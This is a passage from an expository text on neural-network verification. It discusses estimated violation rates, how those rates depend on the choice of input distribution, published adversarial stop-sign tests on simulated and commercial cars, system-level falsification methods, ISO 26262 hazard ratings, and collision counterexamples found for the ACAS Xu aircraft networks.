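One test of multi-level splitting used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Verifiers had already established that 172 of the network's 500 specifications had a counterexample and 328 did not. Multi-level splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and reported a failure rate of zero for the other 328. Random sampling with 10^10 inputs per specification also reported zero for the 328, but it missed the counterexamples for eight of the 172. Random sampling took about three minutes per specification, while a typical run of multi-level splitting took about three seconds.

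The method depends on s(x) rising as inputs get closer to a violation. If the violations sit in a small pocket surrounded by inputs that the network handles confidently, s(x) doesn't guide the random steps toward the pocket, and they may never reach it. Webb and colleagues also tried the method on image classifiers, the largest of which had about two million adjustable numbers. The estimates agreed with random sampling wherever failures were common enough to sample, but there was no independent check on the estimates for the rarest failures.

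Estimated violation rates can reveal changes that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Webb and colleagues further trained a digit classifier for provable robustness to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and measured its violation rates for 50 test digits during this training. The typical rate fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it started to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. A verifier that found a counterexample at 0.3 both before and after would have given the same answer each time.

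A newer method gives guaranteed bounds on the probability of a safe output instead of a statistical estimate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into regions and look for ones that contain only safe or only unsafe inputs. They keep subdividing to narrow the bounds. If, say, the safe regions hold 97% of the probability and the unsafe regions 1%, the probability of a safe output must be between 97% and 99%.

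None of these rates measures how large a violation is. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) criticizes an earlier sampling method for predicting what fraction of future samples will exceed an estimated bound but not by how much.

### Every rate depends on a choice of inputs

Suppose a sign classifier fails on 2% of pictures taken in fog and on one in a million taken in clear weather. It will fail on about one in 5,000 pictures in a city where 1% of the pictures are foggy, and about one in 250 where 20% are. Likewise, nobody can state any real network's violation rate without choosing a distribution of inputs.

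Experiments by Ford and colleagues show how much this choice can matter. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network much better at handling random noise. But on images with drastically changed contrast, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. Someone who tested only with noise would have picked the wrong network for a camera with contrast problems.

An even smaller difference affected an ImageNet network trained on noisy images. It classified 57% of images correctly when the researchers added strong noise directly in the computer's memory, but only 10% on the published version of the same test, which stores the noisy images as compressed files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

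The violation rates for the 172 collision specifications have the same limitation. Webb and colleagues drew inputs evenly from each allowed set, so the rates measure how much of the set violates the specification, not how often real traffic would produce such inputs.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people rarely know the distribution in practice. Earlier researchers typically used normal or uniform noise as an illustration and left users to justify a distribution for their application, which is often infeasible. The paper proposes reporting the worst result across a set of possible distributions. A program searches for the distribution within the ball that causes the most errors.

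The result is no better than the score for any single distribution in the set, and no worse than the worst-case score, which counts an input as a failure if its ball contains even one counterexample. If the set includes every possible distribution, the result equals the worst-case score, because one of those distributions always produces the counterexample. The method therefore still requires choosing which distributions to allow, but a range of plausible camera noise may be easier to defend than one exact formula for it.

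The exact distribution may matter less than this suggests. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, found that robustness to one distribution of random changes generally carried over to others. They recommend choosing a distribution that reflects the kinds of changes the network ought to withstand, even if it doesn't accurately model what will happen. That is a reasonable target for training, but a failure rate under such a distribution doesn't predict how often the network will fail on the road. Ford and colleagues' contrast result also shows that robustness may not carry over to a different kind of change.

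Their paper also shows that counting counterexamples can favour the wrong network. Suppose one network for diagnosing disease from medical images has no counterexample near 80% of the test images, but random scanner noise often fools it on the other 20%. A second network has counterexamples near many more images, but withstands 95% of the random noise overall. If noise fools the first network half the time on its weak images (the paper says only "often"), the first network misdiagnoses 10% of patients and the second misdiagnoses 5%. Patients would be better off with the second network, although its robust accuracy is lower.

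Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that these methods often require another choice: how much of an image's ball may violate the specification before the image no longer counts as robust. Because samples can't establish that share with certainty, someone must also choose a confidence level. The final score is the share of images for which the probability of error is probably below a tolerance, which is hard to interpret. This is a good argument against reporting only a pass or a fail. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by publishing each image's estimated rate and its uncertainty.

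### Do fewer counterexamples mean fewer failures?

A nearby counterexample doesn't imply a high failure rate, but training that removes nearby counterexamples often lowers the rate as well. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. In most cases, adversarial training improved both worst-case robustness and robustness to random changes more than methods designed specifically for random changes did. Those methods had other advantages, such as higher accuracy on unmodified images.

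The isoperimetric theorem helps explain this. If most noisy images are far from any error, the error rate in noise has to be low. But a low error rate still allows a few errors close to the clean image, and a method that trains only on random changes will rarely encounter them. Some researchers accept such errors to keep more of a network's ordinary accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), for example, proposes training networks to withstand most, but not all, changes in the ball.

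An estimate for one network may not apply to another trained in the same way. Le and Cao found that digit classifiers differed widely in how many images a verifier could prove robust, and they repeated the experiment with ten networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points, but the share of images that the verifier proved robust at ε = 0.0009 had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, with a mean of 39.1%.

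Le and Cao also split their 100 test images into two halves to see whether the networks that did best on one half also did best on the other. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for the digits but fell as low as 0.31 for the Mars photographs, so the best network on one set of images may not be the best on another. Ten networks are too few to measure such a correlation precisely. Le and Cao also counted proofs rather than failures in use, and failure rates in use may vary less. Still, an engineer who retrains a network has good reason to measure its failure rate again.

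### How much evidence is one counterexample?

People may still hope to learn something about a network's safety from the fact that it has a counterexample. How much they learn depends on how often safe networks have one too. Call a network unsafe if it would cause serious harm more often than its users can accept. Suppose that half of all networks are unsafe, and that a standard search finds a counterexample in 99% of the unsafe networks and 95% of the safe ones. All of these numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a network is unsafe once the search has found a counterexample is

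(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51.

The counterexample has raised the probability from 50% to 51%, so it is almost no evidence that the network is unsafe.

If the search found a counterexample in only 5% of safe networks, the same calculation would give 95%. So a counterexample is strong evidence of danger when safe networks seldom have one. Safe networks are less likely to have one when the specification closely matches a real hazard, or when the search covers only inputs that occur in use. But safe and unsafe networks alike must have Izza and Marques-Silva's one-pixel pairs, so finding such a pair shouldn't change the probability of danger.

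With the original numbers, a search that finds nothing is more informative than one that finds a counterexample. Only 1% of unsafe networks and 5% of safe ones would pass, so a pass lowers the probability that the network is unsafe from 50% to about 17%. This assumes that the search is equally thorough for every network. If some networks are harder to search without being safer, a pass is weaker evidence of safety.

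Nobody has measured these percentages for real networks in general, because that would require a large collection of networks whose safety is known. Someone who calls a network dangerous because it has a counterexample assumes that safe networks rarely have one. The experiments on noise and distance suggest this assumption is wrong for image classifiers with ordinary training.

### Rare failures in heavy use

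It would also be a mistake to ignore a failure because it is rare. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure, and the inputs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in N inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The expected number of failures is p × N, where p is the probability that an input causes a failure and N is the number of inputs. If p is one in a billion and a service handles a billion inputs a day, it will average about one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure is 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

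The table applies this to the three linear classifiers with σ = 0.1, assuming that every input is a noisy image of the kind described earlier.

| Error rate | Distance to nearest error | Failures at a million inputs a day | Failures at a billion inputs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 10,000 a day | 10 million a day |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 1 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 1 in 2.7 years | 1 a day |

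A large disagreement about a tiny failure rate can matter in practice. The two estimates for Gilmer and colleagues' simple network are 10^-11 and 10^-20. At a billion inputs a day, the first means a failure about every 100 days, and the second means one in about 270 million years. The counterexamples are equally easy to find in either case.

The same formula gives the amount of testing needed to rule out a rare failure. A network with a failure rate of one in a billion has a 5% chance of passing three billion independent random tests without an error. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion therefore needs about three billion clean results, all drawn from the distribution the network will face in use.

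Real inputs are often not independent. If a thousand cars photograph the same sign in the same light, they may all fail together. Suppose a billion inputs a day arrive in groups of a thousand identical ones, and p is still one in a billion. The average is still one failure a day, but the failures now come a thousand at a time, about once every 1,000 days. A year-long test would probably include none of them. For a fleet of vehicles, a thousand failures at once may also be much worse than the same number spread over three years.

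All of these calculations assume that inputs arrive by chance. Webb and colleagues suggest that if an effective adversary chooses the inputs, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than their measure of how common counterexamples are. Their method may also miss that closest counterexample if violations are rarer than the method's minimum probability.

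## Does one component's error make the whole system fail, and how badly?

A self-driving car's camera may take about 20 pictures a second as the car approaches a stop sign. Suppose the object detector, the network that finds signs, vehicles and people in each picture, misses the sign in one of them. This is a component-level error. The car may still stop at the line, because other software stands between the detector and the brakes.

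A tracker combines the detector's results over time, so the sign stays on record if the detector misses it for a frame or two. A planner uses this record to decide whether the car has to stop, and a controller applies the brakes. The car's motion then changes what the camera photographs. For the car to drive past the line, the detector has to miss the sign for long enough that the tracker drops it. That takes six frames in a row with the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 40 with one research tracker.

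For the system to fail, the misses also have to come at the right distance. A car moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop.

| Speed | Stopping distance, hard braking (6 m/s²) | Stopping distance, gentle braking (3.4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

If the tracker has the sign on record when the car reaches this distance, the car can stop in time. If the tracker first records the sign later, the car will cross the line however well the detector works from then on.

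### Attacks that reached the detector but not the brakes

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on detectors would make a car run a stop sign. The attacks are printed patterns that cover part of the sign and make a detector miss it. The team chose the most effective published attack for each of four common detectors and added a second attack for one of them, giving five detector-attack pairs.

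They printed full-size signs and filmed them from the driving lane, from 45 m down to 4 m away. They then measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, and fed these detection rates into a driving simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulator randomly deleted the sign from 60% of the frames at that distance. The simulated car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers. It made ten runs for each pairing at each speed (25, 30 and 35 mph).

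| Attack | Detector | Frames in which the detector missed the sign | Runs in which the car crossed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB | Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

Braking distance explains most of this. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop. Between 15 and 20 m from the sign, YOLOv3 detected the sign with the SIB pattern in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the probability of six in a row is 0.096^6, or about 8 in 10 million. The detector missed the sign many times from farther away, but those misses did no harm because it detected the sign later.

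The averages in the table also make some attacks look stronger than they were, because they give equal weight to all nine distance ranges, including those where a detector can't find an ordinary sign with no pattern on it. YOLOv2 never found the ordinary sign beyond 20 m. By the same measure, an ordinary sign would have an "attack success rate" of about 66% against YOLOv2, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

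The evidence for "no violations" has weaknesses too. A car that crosses the line in 26% of its approaches still has a 5% chance of stopping in all ten runs. Some of the settings are also doubtful because the paper gives conflicting accounts of them. It first reports that the car stopped at every speed when it was not under attack, but later omits YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph, under a rule that keeps only cases in which the car always stopped without an attack.

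Deleting detections at random may also have made the test easier for the car. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a real detector that misses the sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. If a detector misses the sign in 10% of frames, the tracker will keep the sign when the misses are scattered in ones and twos, but may drop it when they come in one unbroken run.

### A small change to the attack, a large change in the car

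The same team then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion, starting with the size of the sign in the picture. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed the car spends equal time on every metre of road, and most of the road is far from the sign, so most frames show a small sign. The number of frames at each pixel width is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 30 pixels occurs four times as often as a width of 60. Earlier attack designers had optimised their patterns for all widths equally.

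The second change was to focus on the distances that matter, from the braking distance to the furthest point where the detector can find a clean sign.

With both changes, the car crossed the line in around 70% of runs on average, up from zero. For YOLOv5 it crossed in 80% of runs at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. At 25 mph the redesigned pattern at first had no effect on the car, because the braking distance is only about 10 m and the pattern hid the sign in 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m. After a further adjustment, the car crossed the line in one run out of ten.

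With YOLOv2 at 25 mph, the component-level average predicted the car's behavior poorly. Changing only the distribution of sign sizes raised the average attack success rate from 71.2% to 74.2%, while the share of runs that crossed the line went from 0% to 90%. Within the critical range of distances, the attack's success rate rose from 33.1% to 54.7%, but the average over all distances reflected little of that increase.

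Even the original attacks caused violations in some settings. In tests of one attack on YOLOv5 at 35 mph, with different trackers and braking rates, the car crossed the line in 18% of runs on average. All of those violations happened with gentle braking, which at 35 mph has to start 36 m from the line, where the pattern hid the sign in nearly every frame.

The team also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a pattern that other researchers had designed to defeat detectors. The original shirt led to a collision in 47% of runs, and a redesigned one in 82%. The paper's conclusion that earlier attacks "cannot achieve any system-level effects" therefore holds only for its stop-sign patterns in its main set-up. It isn't evidence that the simulated car was safe, since the same car failed in most runs against an adjusted pattern.

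These results may also overstate the danger, because the attackers knew the detector's internal numbers and the simulated car relied on its camera alone. The team says the effect on real driving systems remains unclear, and suggests that checking the camera against lidar, which measures distance with laser light, might make the attacks harder.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

Several years earlier, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) had reported a successful attack on a production car. Some researchers had concluded by then that such attacks weren't feasible outside the laboratory. The team, from Harman International's automotive security unit, had no access to the car's software, so they trained their own classifiers on photographs of German speed-limit signs and designed signs that these classifiers misread. They then printed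 the signs and drove the car past them. They report that the signs consistently fooled the car's commercial recognition system, and describe this as the first successful attack of its kind. They had expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on a system they knew nothing about.

Testing one car can't show how common the weakness is. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four vehicle models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from top-selling brands in the United States. One recognised stop signs, two recognised speed-limit signs and one recognised both, for five functions in total. The team tried the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks on each function, in two versions, each designed on a different publicly available detector. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

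Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations failed in every run. The other two succeeded in every run, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%. The papers that introduced the three attacks had reported an average of 51.6% when a pattern was moved from one detector to another.

Those earlier rates did not predict which attack would work. RP2 had the lowest rate, 18.9%, yet one version of it defeated the vulnerable car every time. FTE failed against all four cars despite having the highest rate, 89.8%. The 6.7% average would also mislead a carmaker judging its risk, because no car failed at that rate. Three cars resisted every attack, and the fourth failed in a third of its stop-sign tests.

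Three runs give only a rough estimate of how often a pattern works. A pattern that works 37% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all three, and one that works 63% of the time has the same chance of failing in all three. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would be unlikely to change such uniform results, but the runs took place on the same rooftop car park in similar sunlight, and results might differ elsewhere.

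The team drove at 5 mph and judged success by whether the dashboard displayed the sign. This tests more of the system than checking a detector's output for a single frame, but it doesn't show whether a car would have driven through a junction without stopping. If the driver is the one who stops the car, a missing symbol on the dashboard matters only if the driver also misses the sign.

### Why a false sign is easier than a hidden one

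The team found that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. In one experiment, they showed a sign to a parked car for one second, removed it, waited a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. The three cars still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an undetected object for three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

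This memory makes a sign hard to hide. If the car detects it even once on the way, the sign stays on record, so the attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the success rates at these moments are f₁, f₂, …, fₘ and the moments are independent, the overall success rate is

f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.

An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once. The overall success rate is then

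1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ).

Suppose that hiding works 90% of the time at each moment, while a false sign works only 10% of the time.

| Detection moments | Hiding a real sign works overall | A false sign works overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With 20 moments, the attack that looked nine times weaker is about seven times more likely to work. Wang and colleagues consider two to five moments realistic, because the cars can memorise a sign in one second and a driver approaching at normal speed has it in view for at least two to five seconds. If a single frame were enough, a camera taking 20 frames a second would provide 20 moments in one second.

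The formulas assume that frames are independent, but real frames aren't. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, hiding would work 90% of the time and the false sign 10%, the same as at a single moment. The rates for a real car are probably between these figures and those in the last row of the table.

Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to their own measurements. RP2's average success against the detector it was designed for fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. The second formula gave 87.6% for SIB's false stop sign, although that attack's success per frame was only about a third of the hiding attack's.

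Sign memory can't fully explain why the attacks on the commercial cars failed. The one car that missed stop signs has this memory. The only car without it also recognises stop signs, and it resisted all six attacks, perhaps because its detector didn't respond to these patterns.

Memory changes how much a single counterexample matters. If the network misses a real sign in one frame, the error has little effect as long as the car detects the sign in the next second. But a single false detection might be enough to keep a nonexistent sign on record until the car has passed its supposed location, and a car that acts on the record could brake for no reason.

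### When the network steers directly

Some systems have much less software between the network and the wheels. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used small research vehicles that follow a track at one to two metres a second. A network outputs a point on the road for each camera image, and a simple rule converts that point into a steering command, with no tracker to average out a bad frame.

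The team made ten runs per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. Projecting false lane lines onto the floor changed the steering by 0.27 on the vehicle's own scale, and altering the camera pictures with projected gradient descent changed it by 0.42. Replacing the steering command after the network had produced it caused the largest change, 0.72, but that attack involves no error by the network.

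These results confirm that wrong outputs can affect how a physical vehicle moves. They provide little evidence about counterexamples in small norm balls, because the picture attack could change each colour value by about 57 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with two in the competition benchmark for colour photographs. The attack started with a random change of up to that size and then made ten adjustments, each a hundredth of that size, so most of the alteration was probably noise. It also ran on the vehicle's own processor and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, and the delay may also have disturbed the driving.

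Nguyen and colleagues mainly measured how far the steering command moved from its normal average, rather than crashes or departures from the track, so their figures don't give a system-level failure rate. They also assumed that the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software.

### Searching for the errors that matter

Engineers can start from the dangerous outcome instead of collecting a detector's errors and then asking which are dangerous. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) describes a way to do this using falsification, a search for any one counterexample to a specification. The specification here covers the whole vehicle. In the paper's example, an automatic emergency brake must keep the car at least a set distance, such as 5 m, from any obstacle.

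The car's camera can produce far too many pictures to test, so the method divides the search between two programs. One simulates the car and the brakes without using any pictures, and the other examines the image classifier.

1. The first program simulates the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and records the starting speeds and distances from which the car stays safe.

2. It repeats the simulation with a classifier that is always wrong.

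3. It keeps the situations that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second. The paper calls this set the region of uncertainty, because only here does safety depend on the real classifier.

4. The second program generates pictures that belong to these situations and looks for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.

5. The first program simulates the whole car with the real classifier, starting from the situations in which those errors occur. If the car gets too close to the obstacle, the search has found a system-level counterexample. If not, the two programs adjust the region and try again.

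Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 mph, brakes hard when its classifier detects the obstacle, and must stay at least 5 m away for the next ten seconds. It needs 15 m to stop, so it fails even with a perfect classifier if it starts less than 20 m away. Without braking it would travel 134 m in ten seconds, so a car that starts more than 139 m away passes even if the classifier never detects the obstacle. The classifier can affect the outcome only for starting distances between 20 and 139 m. A counterexample that shows an obstacle 10 m away may be a real classifier error, but by that distance this car has either already started braking or can't meet the specification.

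Dreossi and colleagues generated pictures by placing a car on a photograph of a desert road and varying only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. Each picture therefore corresponds to a point in a cube, and the second program spreads its samples evenly through the cube. In a test on 1,000 such pictures, AlexNet, an early image classifier, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but did well with cars in either lane. Inception-v3, a newer classifier, made fewer errors, but one of them was at a point surrounded by correct answers. An engineer can act on a finding such as "misses cars in the middle of the road" more easily than on a list of altered pixel values.

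The method finds only errors that appear when the chosen features vary, so a search over position and brightness won't find a problem with rain. Its third step assumes that a classifier that is always wrong is at least as dangerous as one that is sometimes wrong. This is reasonable for an obstacle the car must brake for, but a system that switches repeatedly between braking and accelerating could be worse than one that does either consistently. A system may still be unsafe if the search finds nothing, and the paper says that no one can expect a proof of correctness for systems this complex.

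In a later paper, *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) apply the same reasoning to research on adversarial examples in general. They point out that not every adversarial example for a car's network would lead to harm, and recommend looking first for changes that alter what the whole system does.

### How much harm does a failure do?

A system-level failure can still be trivial. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any departure from the system's functional or safety requirements, which covers both stopping ten centimetres past a line and hitting a pedestrian. The stop-sign simulation by Wang and colleagues likewise counts a run as a violation whenever the car passes the line, whether it rolls slightly past it or crosses the junction at full speed.

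The size of the norm ball doesn't show how dangerous a counterexample is. Suppose a detector has two counterexamples, each within 2/255 of the original picture. In one, it mistakes a plastic bag for a dog, and the car brakes on an empty road. In the other, it mistakes a child for a plastic bag, and the car doesn't brake. A verifier gives the same result for both, because ε only limits how much the picture can change and doesn't account for what the car does next.

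Severity can also depend on a fraction of a second. At 30 mph with hard braking, a car that starts to brake 15 m from a pedestrian stops just in time. If it starts at 10 m, it hits the pedestrian at about 17 mph (√(v² − 2ad), where v is the initial speed, a the deceleration and d the braking distance). If it never brakes, it hits the pedestrian at 30 mph, with three times as much energy as at 17 mph. The car covers the 5 m between the two braking points in less than 0.4 seconds, or about seven frames.

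Car makers already have a procedure for rating such differences. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, engineers list hazardous events, each combining a malfunction with a driving situation, and then rate every event in three ways.

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, injuries that are life-threatening or fatal.
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how often the vehicle is in the situation where the malfunction would be dangerous.
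- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates how easily the driver or other people involved could still avoid the harm.

The three ratings together determine how strict the safety requirements must be, from level A, the least strict, to level D, the strictest. When all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's table is equivalent to adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, normal quality management is enough.

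Suppose two vehicles use the same sign classifier, and a verifier finds the same counterexample for both, a slightly altered stop sign that the classifier misses. In the first vehicle, the classifier only controls a symbol on the dashboard. Engineers might rate severity S3 because a crash at a junction can kill, and exposure E4 because cars meet junctions constantly. But most drivers will see the sign for themselves, which suggests a controllability rating of C1. The total is 8, or level B. The second vehicle has no driver, so controllability might be C3, which raises the total to 10, or level D. These ratings are invented, but the difference comes entirely from facts about the vehicles, since the counterexample is identical.

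A norm-ball counterexample consists of a list of pixel values and a wrong label, so engineers can't use it alone to rate severity, exposure or controllability. Severity depends on the car's speed and who is on the crossing, exposure on how often the car drives through such junctions, and controllability on whether anyone could take over in time.

Measuring the violation rate wouldn't supply the exposure rating either, because exposure measures how often the car is in a situation, not how often its classifier fails there. A car may spend a tenth of its time near junctions while its classifier fails there once in a million frames, or it may visit one kind of junction once a year and have its classifier fail every time. Engineers need both numbers to estimate how often harm will occur.

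ISO 26262 is also limited to hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and a network that misreads a sign may be running exactly as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point to two further documents, ISO/PAS 8800 and ANSI/UL 4600, that connect errors in a model with failures of the vehicle. Under any of these, an engineer who receives a counterexample still has to work out whether it could cause a hazardous event, and which one.

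## What does an aircraft controller's failed specification show about collisions?

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and advises them how to avoid it. Engineers have been developing a successor, ACAS X, which includes a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. Developers first built ACAS Xu around a table of more than 2 GB that scores every possible turn in every listed situation. Certified aviation computers may not have that much memory, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 MB.

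ACAS Xu uses seven pieces of information about its own aircraft and another, called the intruder: the distance between them, the direction to the intruder, the direction the intruder is flying, their two speeds, the time until they are at the same altitude, and the previous advisory. It has 45 networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine listed times. Each network takes the other five numbers as input and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, weak turns left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns left or right at 3 degrees per second. The system picks the advisory with the lowest score and chooses again a second later.

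### Ten claims about single advisories

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten specifications, or "properties", for these networks and checked them with a verifier also called Reluplex. All ten are open-loop because each concerns a single run of one network.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | Held on 41 networks, timed out on 4 |
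| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" doesn't get the worst score | Held on 1 network, violated on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, flying toward the aircraft | A turn | Held on all 42 networks tested |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | A turn | Held on all 42 networks tested |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Held on 1 network |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Held on 1 network |
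| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out on 1 network |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Violated on 1 network |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Held on 1 network |
| 10 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Held on 1 network |

Property 2 covers an intruder at least 10.6 miles away that flies at 41 mph or less, while the unmanned aircraft flies at 780 mph or more. A network that violates it ranks "clear of conflict" last and so advises an unnecessary turn. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous advisory, so they may advise an aircraft that is already turning to continue. Even at the highest closing speed, the aircraft would take 44 seconds to come within 500 feet of each other, and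 the system would issue a new advisory every second until then.

The violation of property 8 is a real mistake, because the network's advice differed from the table's. The team had already seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. But this network handles situations where the aircraft will not reach the same altitude for about 100 seconds, so later advisories have plenty of time to correct one wrong turn.

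The meaning of a property can change when other researchers reuse it. Li and colleagues tested their probability bounds on property 2, but they describe it as forbidding "clear of conflict" from getting the best score. If they tested it as described, they counted "clear of conflict" as unsafe even for a slow intruder ten miles away, when it is the sensible advice. The 2026 verification competition still uses Katz and colleagues' ten properties. According to Ladner and colleagues, tools check the first four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems, with about two minutes for each.

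### Passing every property doesn't prevent a collision

Property 3 held on every network that Katz and colleagues tested, but a correct advisory can achieve little on its own in the situation the property covers. The intruder is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, and the two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. They will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, and a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by only about 30 feet in a full second. If they are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises.

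To avoid this, the system has to keep the aircraft out of that situation, which depends on the advisories it gave over the previous minute. Property 3 doesn't cover those advisories. The other nine properties don't connect one advisory to the next either, so networks could satisfy all ten and still steer two aircraft into each other.

### Working backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022) checked whether the networks avoid collisions over a whole encounter in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. An encounter starts with the aircraft just over 60,760 feet (11.5 miles) apart, where the system isn't yet active. There are infinitely many starting positions, and most don't lead close to a collision, so Bak and Tran started from the collisions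 and worked backwards.

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small cells. The coarsest grid used steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. It had about 1.27 million cells, counting the different previous advisories and whether the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other.

2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This has an exact answer because the intruder flies straight and the unmanned aircraft turns at a known rate.

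3. Check whether the system would have given the necessary advisory there. To keep the number of checks finite, Bak and Tran analysed a modified system that rounds its measurements to the nearest grid value before running a network, so that one run covers a whole cell. Discard any cell where the advisory would have been different.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, going back one second at a time. If no cells remain, the rounded system can't reach that near collision. If the aircraft get back to more than 60,760 feet apart, there is a complete path from a valid start to a near collision.

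5. Take a starting point from that path and run the original networks forwards without rounding. If the aircraft have a near collision, the counterexample is real. If they don't, halve one of the grid steps and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a counterexample for the original system. In practice, the coarsest grid usually produced a counterexample in less than a minute, and the original networks failed on it too.

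### The encounters that went wrong

In one counterexample, the unmanned aircraft is flying at 78 mph, and an intruder approaches from behind at 750 mph. Based on the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if neither turned. The system advises "clear of conflict" for seven seconds. It then advises right turns every second, which take the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and 61 seconds after the start the two are 254 feet apart.

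In another counterexample, the unmanned aircraft flies at 96 mph and the intruder at 759 mph. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still end up 309 feet apart. Without any turn, they would have passed about 490 feet apart, which already counts as a near collision, so the system failed to prevent a danger that already existed. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this case by letting the aircraft turn earlier.

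In a third case, the speeds are more ordinary, with the unmanned aircraft at 76 mph and the intruder at 266 mph. Late in the 159-second encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passes directly behind the unmanned aircraft. The system records the intruder's direction as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. Both of those values mean directly behind, so a tiny movement across that point changes the input by nearly 360 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the near collision, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

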